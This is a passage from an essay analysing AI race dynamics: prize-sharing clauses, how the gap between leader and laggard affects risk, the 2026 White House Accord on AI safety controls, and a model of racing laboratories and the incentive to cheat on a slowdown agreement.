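| Leader's safety level | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 10% |
| Leader's average payoff | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Laggard's average payoff | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Even the leader gains in this example, because it gives up part of the prize but is much more likely to survive to collect the rest. The race would be completely safe if the winner gave away 56% of the prize. In a closer race, with a lead of 0.05, the winner would have to give away about 93%. Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Learning who is ahead rarely makes a firm want to withdraw.

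The clause makes this race safer by letting the leader relax, but it could also restrain a gambling laggard. At an enmity of 0.33, the laggard in the one-decision example would expect a payoff of −0.33 from waiting and −0.34 from deploying, so it would wait.

Both results depend on the promise being believable. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would block it. A company that had just built transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore a court order to pay. The clause would do less for rival states, whose fear of defeat is more about security than money. They need something closer to a guarantee that the winner will leave them alone, which is hard to make credible.

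### Changing the gap

In Stafford and colleagues' model of a race, a hostile laggard is most dangerous when it is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning. An outsider could therefore reduce the danger by helping either the laggard catch up or the leader pull further away.

Stafford and colleagues discuss the choice from the viewpoint of middle powers watching the United States and China compete. These countries might help the laggard by sharing research with it, or widen the lead by joining the chip export restrictions that the United States introduced in 2022.

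Either policy can backfire if it stops partway. In the worked case with an enmity of 0.9, helping a hopeless laggard become a capable one would raise the risk of disaster from 8% to 41%, and holding back a rival that was level could do similar harm. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that in a race that ends when one side gives up, both sides would cut the most corners just before that point. Widening the lead would take the race through that stage.

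Whether helping the laggard catch up lowers or raises the risk also depends on enmity, which nobody can measure precisely. When enmity is low, such help can raise the risk, so a government that overestimated the hostility between two rivals could make their race more dangerous by trying to balance it. Adding more capable competitors creates another problem, because each then has less hope of winning by patient work.

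For these reasons, Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their result as general advice to shrink or widen gaps. They think it may be more effective to build institutions that create trust, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying a particularly dangerous technology.

They are similarly careful about sharing safety research, because a small improvement can tempt a cautious rival to deploy. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead.

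### Limiting the dangerous action itself

With a rule against the gamble, no one has to work out what a trailing competitor wants. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

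The accord asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
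3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The pact states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact lets the companies decide the extent of their own oversight.

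Reviewers had found no meaningful safety team at xAI, so keeping these promises would be a large change for the company. But the Chinese developers and smaller companies with less to lose haven't signed. Relying on a board for oversight is also a weakness, because a board answers to shareholders, who may gain from a gamble, whereas a bank examiner works for the public, which bears the losses. Independent directors would help only if they were willing to act against the shareholders' interests.

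Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that the accord will not slow the race. He models three identical laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Working faster leaves less time to learn how to make the technology safe. Each laboratory keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner, but if it slows down, it reduces only the third of the danger that comes from its own work and loses ground in the contest for a commercial prize.

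| Policy | Computing power spent on capability research | Months until AI surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Best common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| One laboratory follows the best common rule alone | 35% at its rivals | 20 at its rivals | 57% |
| No limit on speed, but safety's share rises from 5% to 25% | 75% | 16 | 54% |

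The last row comes closest to what the accord's audits might achieve. If the audits led every laboratory to spend five times as much of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall, but the laboratories would give up some of the extra safety to go faster, which the accord allows. In the model, racing laboratories accept another month's delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as a common rule would require, and most of that difference comes from competition for the prize.

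These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk without limits is 25%, the best common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest accounts for a smaller share of the difference.

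His laboratories are also identical and none starts behind, so the model doesn't directly cover laggards. It also has no long shots to take, because research progresses at a predictable speed. A laggard might gamble by releasing an unchecked system, which audits are meant to catch. The accord could therefore be more useful against reckless releases than against speed, if someone outside the company could act on the auditors' findings.

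Governments have stronger tools than the accord. The Center for American Progress reports that the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. This restricted one of the leaders, but it shows that a government can stop a release without first making the developer fear bankruptcy.

Rivals would need to cooperate to set a common rule on speed, which competition law may discourage. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes new laws and regulatory guidance to let developers coordinate on safety. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output.

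He finds one other way to slow the race, having every laboratory publish its discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so nobody would gain by hurrying. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the technology.

An equal slowdown preserves the existing order, so a laggard might agree to it in public and break it in secret. Gan's formula for the contest gives a rough estimate of how much the laggard would gain. A laboratory a year behind two level rivals would win the prize 17% of the time, and secretly gaining six months would raise that to 24%. If all three were level, the same six months would raise a cheat's chance from 33% to 44%. By this measure a laggard has less to gain from cheating than a level competitor does, so inspectors would be wrong to watch only the laggard.
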